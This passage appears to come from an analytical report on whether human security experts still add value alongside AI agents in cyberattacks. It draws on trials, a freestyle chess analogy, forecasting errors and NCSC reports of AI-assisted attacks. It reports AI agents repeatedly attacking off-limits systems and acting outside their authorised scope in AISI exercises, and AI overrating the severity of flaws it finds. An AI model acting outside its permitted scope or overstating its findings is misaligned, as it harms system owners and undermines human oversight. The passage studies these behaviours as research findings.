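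The researchers' best evidence only partly supports a supervisory role for human experts. In 44 tests, an agent's success rate rose from 20% to 43% when the researchers gave it a continually updated analysis of possible attacks and defences. With so few tests, the difference could be due to chance. An algorithm also produced the analysis, so the human expertise went into designing the tool, as it did with Fuzzilli, and the agent benefited without human supervision.

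Other evidence fits the view better. Daniel Stenberg finds that AI still overrates the importance of flaws in curl. In the matched-pair penetration tests, the AI repeatedly attacked off-limits systems. AISI also found agents acting outside their authorised scope in an exercise covering seven models and 122 runs.

These jobs matter more to defenders than to attackers, since criminals have no permitted scope to respect and can check many results by trying them. Attackers who want to avoid detection may still need someone to restrain the agent, which is one reason tests with active defenders would be informative.

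Choosing a target may not take much expertise either. Anyone can want to attack a particular company. Judging which systems are likely to be weak takes skill, but AI already does some of that, as when Claude Mythos Preview rated the files in OpenBSD. A human could therefore remain in charge of every attack without knowing anything about security.

### Freestyle chess as a precedent

Chess is the usual example of people and machines doing better together. Deep Blue, a chess computer, beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, but people could still improve on the programs' play for years afterwards. In freestyle chess, players could use any computer help. Two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won a well-known online tournament in 2005, beating grandmasters who also had computer help. Hydra, a specialised chess supercomputer, lost to people using much weaker machines.

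Kasparov credited the amateurs' win to their skill at managing their computers. They knew which program to trust in each kind of position and how to make the programs look deeper. This resembles 0ca's experience at NeuroGrid, where the most important decisions were about which models to run and how much to spend. Since the losing side included far better chess players, the result is stronger evidence for the value of working well with machines than for the value of expert intuition.

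The advantage didn't last. Chess programs improved so much over the following decade or so that a person who overrules one now usually makes its play worse. In correspondence chess, where players have days to consult programs, almost every game between strong players is a draw.

How long human judgement remained useful alongside chess computers is a poor guide to how long it will remain useful in security. Chess has fixed rules and a board both players can see in full, while a network has hidden parts, is changed repeatedly by its owners, and gives the searcher no complete list of possible actions. These differences could keep human judgement useful for longer than in chess.

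Other differences from chess suggest the opposite. A tiny human improvement can decide a chess game because both players may have the same program. An attacker can try a thousand targets and needs only one to be badly defended, so the attacker's AI doesn't have to be better than the best human–AI team, or even a good human. AI has also improved much faster since 2024 than chess programs did after 1997.

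### When forecasters misplace the credit

Suppose forecasters credit experts with work the AI did. They might estimate that 200 skilled attackers can each guide 50 attempts a year and that 10% succeed, for a total of 1,000 successful attacks. But if the agent succeeds 8% of the time without guidance, 20,000 people could each make 50 attempts a year and succeed 80,000 times in total. The forecast would be too low by a factor of 80, even though the forecasters misjudged the success rate by only two percentage points.

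Crediting the AI with the experts' work leads to different mistakes. Forecasters may predict many attacks by novices that never happen, and people may then pay less attention to the next warning. Governments may concentrate on keeping the newest models away from the public and overlook skilled groups that achieve nearly as much with older models and their own judgement. A company may lay off its security experts because it thinks the AI found everything, and realize too late that the experts had been choosing where it searched.

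The first mistake probably does more harm now, because recent forecasts have been too low more often than too high. AISI has repeatedly raised its forecasts during 2026. Its chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer."

### Why human trials age before publication

RAND's trial used the best models of August 2025 but wasn't published until 28 May 2026. At the growth rate AISI estimated in February, the length of tasks AI could complete would have grown almost fourfold in between.

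Human trials are slow because researchers have to recruit people, schedule their sessions, mark their work and analyse the results. They also have to choose the model early, because changing it halfway would spoil the comparison. Tests of AI alone avoid most of this. AISI, for example, published GPT-6.2 Astra's results less than three weeks after testing it.

The newest public evidence on autonomy at any given time therefore comes from a later generation of AI than the newest evidence on uplift. The same mismatch weakened the reverse-engineering comparison, and it can make people seem to add nothing to what AI can do alone.

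Researchers could reduce the problem by keeping each trial's tasks and human-only results, then testing every new model on the same tasks without human help. Human-only results go out of date more slowly than AI results, although people may do worse unassisted as they get used to working with AI. Once a new model solves all the tasks, as happened in RAND's rerun, a smaller group of experts could work with it on harder ones.

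The fair comparison for those experts is the extra computing their pay would buy. Ten hours of a professional's time at $60 an hour costs as much as three or four more runs of GPT-6.2 Astra at its median cost on Zero Energy. If an expert adds less than those runs would, the money is better spent on the runs, though a spy agency that already employs experts might use them anyway.

### Observations that would favour each view

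| View | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Experts stay multipliers | Experts with the newest agent solve Elite-level tasks that the agent fails even with more computing, and their advantage persists across model generations | Extra computing closes the gap |
| Experts' usefulness is brief | The expert's contribution shrinks with each generation, until novices and experts do equally well with the same agent | The contribution recovers whenever researchers move to harder, unfamiliar targets |
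| Experts become supervisors | Experts add little on a fixed target but a lot when someone has to choose targets or judge reports | Agents choose and check as well as experts do, or people with no security knowledge supervise equally well |

Different views could be right for different tasks. Experts might stop mattering for attacks on ordinary company networks years before they stop mattering for finding flaws in a heavily tested browser.

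In September 2026, the UK's NCSC had not yet seen attacks rise in line with the record number of patches. By 24 November, it had noticed "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The agency linked this rise to easily available attack software, used with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. The attacks involved no new weaknesses.

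So far, attackers seem to be using AI mainly for speed and volume, which requires little expert insight. The agency's chief executive, Richard Horne, expects this pattern to continue. *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that in early November he warned of an "unprecedented rise" in incidents, which he attributed to old, tolerated vulnerabilities rather than to new methods. But a skilled group that used AI to find a zero-day would try to keep it secret, so these records are least likely to include the attacks that would reveal most about experts.
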